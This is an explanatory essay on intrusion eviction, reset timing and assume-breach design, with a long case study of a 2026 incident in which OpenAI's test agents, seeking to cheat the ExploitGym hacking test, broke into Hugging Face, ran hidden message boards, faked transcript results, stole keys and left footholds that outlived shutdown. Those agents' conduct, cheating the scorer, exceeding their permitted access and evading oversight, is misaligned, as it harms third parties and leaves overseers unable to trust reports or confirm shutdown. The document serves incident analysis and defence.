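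Later work has looked for better timing than a fixed schedule. *Optimal Security Response to Network Intrusions in IT Systems* presents TOLERANCE, a system that uses feedback to decide when a replica should recover. This can avoid unnecessary restarts, but an intruder who triggers no alerts may not trigger a recovery either. It would be safer to restart early in response to alerts while keeping a maximum time between restarts.

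### How often to reset

Frequent resets interrupt people's work, so a company needs some way to decide how often to do them. *FlipIt* (van Dijk, Juels and colleagues, 2013) models the problem as a game in which an attacker and a defender compete for one resource, such as a password or a server. Either player can take control at any time by making a move, and neither can see who has control without making one. Each player's score is the share of time they control the resource minus a penalty for the moves they make.

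Suppose an attacker must control a server for ten days to recoup the expense of breaking in. If the company resets the server every *T* days and the attacker cannot tell when, a break-in lasts *T*/2 days on average, so it is unprofitable when *T* is less than 20. An attacker who knows the reset times can break in immediately after each one and keep control for all *T* days, so the company has to reset more often than every ten days to make those break-ins unprofitable.

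| Reset interval | Attacker who cannot see the resets | Attacker who knows the reset times |
|---|---|---|
| 25 days | Gets 12.5 days on average, so attacks | Gets 25 days, so attacks |
| 15 days | Gets 7.5 days on average, so gives up | Gets 15 days, so attacks |
| 8 days | Gets 4 days on average, so gives up | Gets 8 days, so gives up |

In general, if a break-in takes effort worth *c* days of control to the attacker, the threshold is 2*c* for the first attacker and *c* for the second. The middle row is the dangerous case because the company may believe it resets often enough while the attacker controls the server almost all the time. This is realistic for passwords, since a thief can find out when a password has changed by trying to log in.

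Resetting at unpredictable times helps the company. Van Dijk and colleagues show that if the waiting times between resets follow an exponential distribution, knowing when the last reset happened does not help the attacker predict the next one. The attacker then gives up if resets come at least once every *c* days on average. If the company resets less often, it still keeps control part of the time, whereas on a fixed schedule it would have no control against the same attacker.

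Frequent resets make sense only if they are cheap. If each reset costs as much as one day of control over the server is worth, resetting every ten days uses up 10% of the server's value. If each reset costs as much as 12 days of control, the company spends more on resets than the server is worth. Van Dijk and colleagues therefore recommend making resets cheaper, for example by using virtual machines that staff can replace from a clean copy.

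The model leaves out several things that matter after an eviction:

- The attacker wants control for a large share of the time. One who needs a single hour to copy a database or wipe the backups may find a break-in worthwhile however often the company resets.
- Each break-in costs the same. In practice, an attacker who has found a flaw can often use it again for almost nothing, and the threshold then falls from ten days to perhaps an hour. Repairing the flaw may do more good than resetting faster.
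- Every reset works completely. *BG-FlipIn* (2025) keeps the rule that nobody can control only part of the resource, but a company that resets a password may leave an implant in place.
- There is only one resource. *FlipDyn in Graphs* (2024) describes an extension called FlipThem, in which the attacker needs either all of several resources or just one. A network where any laptop will do is much harder to defend than one where the attacker needs every server. *Defending Against Stealthy Attacks on Multiple Nodes with Limited Resources* (2015) adds limits on what each side can spend.

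Most companies don't know what a break-in costs their attacker, so they can't use the formula to calculate the right interval. The model is more useful for showing that a regular, well-known schedule can fail completely, and that halving the cost of a reset may be worth more than buying another alarm.

### Objections to assuming breach

An organisation can use the assumption that an intruder is still inside as an excuse not to finish an eviction, for example by declining to pay for rebuilding its last four servers. Segmentation and least privilege restrict an intruder who starts from an ordinary machine, but they do little against one who controls the system that grants access. Rose and colleagues list subversion of that system among the threats to zero trust, and Fire Ant's control of its victims' authentication servers shows that this is a practical concern. A company that assumes breach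 therefore needs to evict intruders from those few systems more thoroughly than before. It should also remove every other foothold it knows about, because leaving one in place helps the intruder without benefiting the company.

The expense and work involved are a stronger objection for small organisations. They must work out who needs access to what, replace old software that cannot check each request, and help employees whom the new rules lock out by mistake. Rose and colleagues recommend introducing the changes gradually, and *Implementing a Zero Trust Architecture* describes example designs that NIST developed with 24 collaborators. The example company could first protect its most valuable accounts with separate administrator workstations and expiring cloud tokens, and make the other changes later.

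Critics can also rightly object that no observation could refute the assumption that the intruder is still inside. Herley makes the same objection to security claims in general. A consultant could use the assumption to justify any purchase.

An organisation that assumes an intruder is inside is setting a condition for its design, much as an architect plans fire exits without predicting a fire. It can then test its claims about that design. It might claim that an intruder who controls one laptop cannot reach the directory server within five days, or that a stolen token stops working after 24 hours. A red team could disprove the first claim in an afternoon, and an administrator can check the second with a copied token. The organisation has no good reason to buy a new product unless it can name a test the product would help it pass.

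Such tests are also the most direct way to find out whether the posture reduces damage or speeds up detection. Average dwell times cannot show this, because they combine companies that work this way with companies that don't. In 2020 Rose and colleagues still listed attackers' response to zero trust as a gap in knowledge. CISA, which doesn't sell security products, found in its 2026 exercise at the water utility that quick detection at the first workstations did not keep the red team from taking over the domain later. The exercise covered one network and included no comparison before and after a change, so it cannot show how much any single control would have helped. The example company could make that comparison by giving a red team the same ordinary laptop before and after introducing segmentation, and recording how far the team gets and how long the defenders take to notice.

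## Can anyone certify that every instance of an AI system has been stopped?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, without being asked to. They were looking for ways to cheat on a test of hacking skill called ExploitGym. Hugging Face had to evict them as it would any other intruder, but OpenAI was running the agents on its own computers, so it could try to switch them off before finding out everything they had done.

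It ought to be easier to verify that every instance has stopped than that an intruder has been evicted, and for the agents themselves it probably was. But OpenAI reported in August that it had found another version of the model six days after the shutdown seemed complete. The agents had also left accounts, keys and programs behind.

### What has to stop

An instance is one running copy of an AI model, with its context, tools and credentials. The model runs on specialised chips, while its tools usually run in a container, an isolated environment where the agent can execute commands. Cutting off the model stops the agent from choosing new actions, but a program it has already started in the container may keep running.

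At OpenAI's offices, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), researchers from METR and Redwood Research, which study risks from AI, investigated the agents' behaviour. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, describes an agent that started a background program to post messages automatically. The program posted one about three and a half hours after the agent's transcript, the record of its reasoning and actions, ended. The researchers think the agent was probably still running and the end of its transcript was missing, but the program may have kept running after the agent stopped. Either way, the transcript alone would not have shown what was still running.

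The statement "every instance has been stopped" can leave out a lot. Something could remain in three places, including copies of the model's weights. These are the numbers the model learned in training, and anyone who wants to run it needs them.

| What could remain | Evidence that no activity is seen | Evidence that the known footholds are removed | Could anyone show that no foothold remains? |
|---|---|---|---|
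| Instances on the operator's own servers | Job records and network traffic | A record that each known job has ended | Yes, if the operator can account for every chip that could run the model |
| Accounts, keys, scheduled jobs and programs that the agents left | Logs from every system they reached | A check of each item on the list | Only where the operator has rebuilt the machine or replaced every key |
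| Copies of the weights on outside machines | Reports from outsiders | Confirmation from whoever holds each known copy | Only if traffic records show that no copy could have left |

These answers are inferences from how such systems work, and the July incident tests several of them.

Whoever makes the claim also has to say which models it covers. Wijk and colleagues estimate that about 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model and about 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also offers to the public. OpenAI shut down the research model but kept offering GPT-5.6 Sol, whose public version has safeguards that the test version lacked. That seems reasonable, but it means OpenAI never stopped every instance of every model involved, and it didn't claim to.

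### Counting the agents

OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in these tests and meant to isolate them from each other, but some set up a message board inside Artifactory, the internal store where they got software packages. Wijk and colleagues count roughly 1,200 agents that used the main board between 8 and 13 July, and roughly 700 that joined the attack on Hugging Face.

Both numbers come from transcripts. OpenAI searched its records for the board's address and found 1,196 transcripts, which the investigators combined with a smaller set they already had. They then had an AI model read the transcripts and mark the agents that had taken part in the attack.

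Usually only the operator of an AI system has the records needed to count its instances. As the victim of an attack, Hugging Face could count actions but had no such records. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes more than 17,000 recorded events and a "swarm of short-lived sandboxes", but gives no number of agents, and the company didn't yet know which model was behind them.

To check how complete their transcripts were, the investigators also picked 100 messages from the board at random and tried to trace each one to the agent that wrote it. They found the exact action for 93 and the likely agent for another six, and concluded that their transcripts covered the agents behind well over 95% of the board's activity. One untraced message in 100 is compatible with a true miss rate of up to about 4.7%, at 95% confidence.

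Few threat hunts could run such a test, because hunters don't normally have the intruder's own records. But the test measures coverage of messages, not of agents. It would miss an agent that never posted to the board, even one that caused trouble elsewhere, and the result would be the same.

A search that starts from known traces can miss most of what it is looking for. OpenAI had chosen the investigators' earlier, smaller set of about 285 transcripts by looking for signs of known steps in the intrusion. When the investigators and OpenAI traced messages about the attack, they found that this set contained only about 30% of the relevant activity. The investigators had noticed the problem because they asked how OpenAI had chosen the transcripts and tested the answer.

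The transcripts were not entirely reliable. At least 96 contained results that agents had faked. In one, a command that should have printed "REAL" returned "SPOOFTEST". The investigators found only small experiments in faking results, but they could not rule out subtler fakes. OpenAI writes that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders or monitors see. The two accounts may refer to different logs, but OpenAI should explain the difference, because responders would use these transcripts to list what the agents had created.

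The investigators also had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of the material, even though agents running on that model had joined the attack. They saw no sign of deception but say they might have missed it. This resembles relying on a suspect machine's own list of running programs, though the investigators could check some of the model's answers against the raw records.

### A clean-up that lasted two days

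OpenAI had already cleaned up a system its agents had compromised once that month. On 5 July, after an outage, responders found that agents had taken control of Artifactory, added an administrator account and installed plug-ins that could run commands. OpenAI took the system offline, revoked the agents' credentials and switched to a rebuilt copy early on 6 July. OpenAI resumed the hacking tests on 7 July, and just after midnight on 8 July, agents reached the internet through the rebuilt copy.

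According to OpenAI, the agents used a different flaw, so this looks like a new break-in rather than access the rebuild had missed. The rebuild had also erased the old message board, but agents soon created another. OpenAI had trained the research model while agents could use such boards and reach the internet. It found that training had sometimes rewarded improvised communication, and it thinks this probably made a message board a more obvious idea to the agents.

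A human intruder also remembers a network after an eviction, but here the operator itself starts the next intruder. Even if OpenAI had proved on 6 July that no instance was running and no foothold remained, starting the same model again would have recreated the problem. Certifying that every instance has stopped therefore doesn't show that restarting them is safe.

### Switching the agents off

At 12:03 UTC on 19 July, OpenAI's monitoring raised the alert that led to the final shutdown. Responders began stopping the tests at 17:37. Between those times, agents read 956 stored secrets, took control of an underlying server and created a new administrator account.

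| Date | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| 19 July | Began stopping the active ExploitGym tests |
| 20 July | Blocked new runs of the test, removed 22 administrator accounts and disabled 311 repositories that agents had used for messages |
| By 23 July | Received reports that all workloads using the research model's family had shut down, and locked down the weights |
| 25 July | Stopped all training and use of the research model and models derived from it |
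| 29 July | Shut down another version from the same family, which had little traffic |

The last row shows that "all" can be wrong even on an operator's own servers. OpenAI writes that the workloads "were reported shut down" by 23 July, which presumably means each team reported on the workloads it knew about. The remaining version was a checkpoint, a copy of the weights saved during training. It had little traffic, so watching for unusual activity would have been a poor way to find it. OpenAI doesn't say that this checkpoint did anything harmful.

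An operator could get stronger evidence by counting hardware. Suppose it has 10,000 chips that can run the model. Its records show that 9,400 are running other named jobs and 560 are idle, which leaves 40 unexplained. The operator can switch off those 40 without knowing what they are doing. It would also need to confirm that the 9,400 jobs are labeled correctly and that its count includes rented chips. The operator still starts from a much better position than a company looking for a stolen password, because a large model cannot run without hardware that somebody pays for.

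If all the instances rely on one serving system for model outputs, shutting that system down stops them all. An operator can also prevent anyone from loading the weights again by encrypting them and withdrawing the key, although a copy already in a chip's memory will keep running until someone stops it.

OpenAI says it is now building a tool that will let responders find tests across the company by workload, agent type or task and stop them "quickly and conclusively". It evidently didn't have a complete tool of this kind in July.

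Responders evicting an ordinary intruder have to choose between acting early, which can warn the intruder, and waiting to learn the full extent of the intrusion. Switching agents off also avoids this choice, because a stopped instance can't react to a warning. If the operator can stop every instance at once, it makes sense to do that first and investigate afterwards, keeping copies of the containers as evidence. More than five hours passed between the alert and the first stops, which gave the agents time to create more for OpenAI to clean up.

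A reliable way to stop agents helps little unless someone decides to use it. OpenAI had passed up an earlier chance on 27 June, when responders linked suspicious network activity to an ExploitGym test but the staff on call advised that they didn't need to stop it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this as one of several missed or neglected warnings.

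### What the agents left behind

Stopping an instance does not remove what it has made. The agents left several kinds of foothold:

- A control program on Hugging Face's servers checked a public dataset for new commands every five seconds. It would have kept checking with no agent running, and anyone able to write to that dataset might have been able to use it.
- Agents obtained access tokens for Artifactory that were valid for a year, although their own runs lasted days at most.
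- One agent replaced a trusted software package in Artifactory's cache with its own. The replacement would have run when a test machine next fetched it. OpenAI found no evidence that any machine did.
- Agents left automatic traps that sent information about the test's scoring to the message board after the agents themselves had finished.
- They also left notes. The agent that started the main board passed its findings to a later agent with the same task, which went on to direct hundreds of others.

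Notes do nothing by themselves, but a new instance can use them to continue the work of one that has stopped. Disabling the 311 repositories was therefore as important as stopping the agents that wrote in them.

The clearest example came on 19 July, a week after most of the agents that had attacked Hugging Face had stopped. Earlier agents had stolen the key that Artifactory used to sign its access tokens and left key material and code for forging tokens in a part of the store that anyone on the system could read. Agents running on a different internal model found these files and used them to make themselves administrators. OpenAI notes that these new agents "did not need to maintain a persistent implant", because they could create new credentials whenever they needed them.

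For this second case, OpenAI had to do the same work as any other victim. It says that it wiped the servers it knew the agents had compromised, "removed known footholds" and started to rebuild the whole cluster. The removal covered only known footholds, and the rebuild was meant to deal with any others in the cluster. OpenAI also removed Artifactory from the research environment, which should have made the year-long tokens useless there whether or not it had a full list of them.

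But the agents had worked on systems that OpenAI could not rebuild. They had used a machine that a customer rented from the cloud company Modal, an account at a service that OpenAI calls "Organization 1", and public text-sharing sites. OpenAI could ask these companies to search their own systems, and several cooperated. Modal confirmed that its platform was not compromised, but that does not rule out something remaining on the customer's machine.

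### What each body said about the end

| Who | What they said | What they left open |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, 16 July | It had "eradicated" the foothold in the affected clusters, rebuilt the compromised machines and replaced the affected credentials | Whether the intrusion had affected partner or customer data, and which model was responsible |
| OpenAI, August | It had removed the known footholds and shut down the research model's family | Whether any unknown foothold or copy remained |
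| Wijk and colleagues, August | Nothing about remaining access | OpenAI's clean-up, and everything after 13 July |

Hugging Face made the strongest claim of the three without knowing who the intruder was. OpenAI's agents did not begin to shut down for another three days. Even so, the claim appears to have held up. The transcripts support Hugging Face's account that the agents lost access to its systems on 13 July, and OpenAI reports no meaningful attack on Hugging Face after that date.

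Hugging Face could also compare its list of stolen credentials with some that the agents had stored, a small test but one that few victims of a break-in get. On 20 July, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored at Organization 1, and asked Hugging Face to replace them. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, writes that Hugging Face had already revoked them. OpenAI later reported, more precisely, that Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials, but did not say how many it had found.

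Hugging Face's remaining questions later narrowed. Schneier (2026) reports in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* that the only customer content the agents had accessed was five datasets, apparently connected to hacking tests.

Nobody independent has publicly confirmed that the shutdown was complete. The security firm CrowdStrike helped OpenAI validate its key findings, but OpenAI doesn't say that these included the shutdown. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. OpenAI set the dates they could examine and could remove non-public information from their report. They could not query the research model or search OpenAI's systems directly. According to The Decoder, METR acknowledges that a full investigation of an agent's behaviour and its causes could take weeks or months. Certifying a shutdown would be a different job, requiring hardware records and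 lists of stored weights more than the agents' reasoning.

### Copies of the weights outside the operator's reach

If someone copies a model's weights to another company's machine, the original stays in place and works as before. The operator could then switch off every chip it owns without affecting the copy.

OpenAI says its agents took material from Hugging Face, including code, credentials and datasets, but it reports no theft of weights by the agents. It has since moved the research model's checkpoints into restricted storage, removed the available copies from their old locations and begun to change the encryption keys. These steps make a future theft harder but can't establish whether one has already happened.

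The incident offers only partial evidence about whether agents could create such a copy. The agents reached the internet, took control of a rented machine outside OpenAI, and uploaded a private file to a public site in encrypted pieces. These skills would all be useful for moving weights. But the largest file OpenAI reports them downloading was 731 MB, far smaller than a large model. They would also have needed enough suitable chips to run the copy. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents were mainly trying to understand and fool the test's scorer, so the incident provides little evidence about whether agents would try to copy themselves.

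The operator can rule out some thefts because the weights are so large. A model with a trillion numbers, stored at two bytes each, takes up 2,000 GB. A less precise version that stores each number in a quarter of the space still takes up 500 GB. If reliable meters show that only 50 GB has left the storage system since the model was created, neither version can have left that way. This is better evidence than a lack of alarms, because it doesn't depend on recognising the theft.

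The meters must cover every route, including backups and employees' downloads, and be outside the agents' control. In July, agents reached the internet through a shared service that OpenAI had intended for software packages. A meter on the direct connection alone would have missed that traffic. Copying the full 2,000 GB at 100 MB a second would take less than six hours, so an operator with a one-day gap in its records cannot rule out a theft.

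If a copy may have left the network, the operator can ask cloud companies to look for it and can watch for signs that someone is using it. Neither step can show that no copy exists, because someone could keep the weights on a disk and never run them.

Nobody can certify that every instance of a model has been stopped if its developer has published the weights. Hugging Face analysed the attack with one such model, GLM-5.2, because commercial models had refused to process the attack data. It ran the model on its own computers, so the developer could not have switched that copy off. An agent with money and internet access could also rent a machine and run a published model there with instructions to continue its work. Stopping every instance of the agent's own model would not affect that successor.

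### Do the responders' methods still work?

Monitoring works well for detecting a large group of busy agents. The 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files in about five days, so even an hour of silence would be good evidence that they had stopped, provided the monitoring covered the systems they were using. It would be much weaker evidence that no inactive checkpoint or stored key remained. The formula for silence still applies, but it needs separate detection probabilities for running agents and for what they leave behind.

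Agents can also go silent for a reason that nobody has recorded. At about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, a large share of the agents on the board stopped at the same time, and by early that morning all of the attack's main coordinators had gone. Wijk and colleagues don't know why, but they suspect that an outside process ended the runs. That would mean the biggest drop in the attack came before Hugging Face locked the remaining agents out. Anyone watching from Hugging Face might have concluded that its defences had caused the drop. An operator should be able to say when each instance stopped and what stopped it.

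Some agents that lost access waited. One received an error message after its credentials stopped working, assumed the service was busy or broken, and decided to wait for it to recover. If an operator blocks an agent's access without ending its run, the agent may stop making requests and try again later.

Hunters looking for AI agents have an advantage over hunters in an ordinary network, because they can read the agents' reasoning as well as their actions. They also have much more to read. Hugging Face used AI to finish in hours a reconstruction that it says would normally take days, and Wijk and colleagues could not have finished in time without AI. But their AI assistants made mistakes that went unnoticed for some time, including leaving out a large amount of data, so a fast hunt that finds nothing may deserve less confidence than a slow one.

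Canary credentials look promising here because the agents searched widely for exposed credentials, tried the ones they found and shared the working ones on their board. A well-placed canary among the 956 secrets that agents read on 19 July would have had a good chance of raising an alarm, but only if an agent had tried to use it. At least one agent chose between stolen Hugging Face credentials by picking an account that looked more established, so a canary with no history may attract fewer attempts. OpenAI is adding "deception-based tripwires" to its research systems.

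An alarm is harder to interpret after a shutdown. The agents put some stolen data on public sites, where other people may have found it. An attempt to use an old key could come from an instance that is still running, a program that an instance left behind, or a stranger who copied the key. The operator should reopen the investigation in any of these cases, but only the first would show that the shutdown failed.

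The assume-breach approach carries over most directly to AI agents. OpenAI's new design for its research systems assumes that agents may take over a container, a service or a whole server, and puts separate barriers around each. Short-lived credentials would be especially useful, because an agent's run has a limited budget and rarely needs a key that lasts a year. Speed is the main difficulty. The July agents went from running code on one Hugging Face server to controlling several clusters in under 13 hours, so a daily reset would have come too late to prevent much of the damage.

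An operator could also test its shutdown by starting harmless instances in unlikely places, much as a company can plant test footholds for its hunters. But it should judge the test by hardware records, not by how the agents behave. The July agents believed that a scorer would read their transcripts, although OpenAI had set up no such check, and many looked for ways to make their cheating appear legitimate. Agents that respond like this to an imagined check might also behave differently in a shutdown drill they recognise.

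### Is a shutdown easier to verify than an eviction?

The best argument that stopping every instance of an AI is easier to certify than removing every human intruder is that the operator can stop an instance without detecting it. Every instance depends on chips, electricity and a copy of the weights, all of which the operator can control. T-Mobile could be certain about one connection after cutting its cable, and an AI company can do the same to an entire data centre. The company also has the agents' transcripts, whereas the victim of a human spy has to guess what the spy was thinking.

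The opposing argument is that shutting down an AI system also means evicting it from the networks it has entered. OpenAI's agents left footholds in its own systems and in those of other organisations, so OpenAI had to remove these as well as stop the agents. Hundreds of agents had been working at once, which left more footholds to remove and made the records harder to read. Unlike an ordinary intruder, a model can also be in several places at once, running unchanged on any suitable machine that holds its weights. In the worst case, the operator would have to prove that no such machine exists anywhere.

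Which argument is right depends on what the agents could reach. If the operator can show that the agents never left their containers, it only has to account for its own hardware, which is easier than proving a company network clean. If they reached other systems, the operator faces an ordinary eviction with more intruders and better records. If they could have copied the weights out through a route nobody was metering, the operator is worse off than most victims of a break-in, who can rebuild their own networks, because nobody can rebuild every computer that might hold a copy.

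Based on the published evidence, the July incident was of the second kind. OpenAI could stop the agents within hours of deciding to, but took ten days to find the last known checkpoint and has not claimed that nothing else remains.
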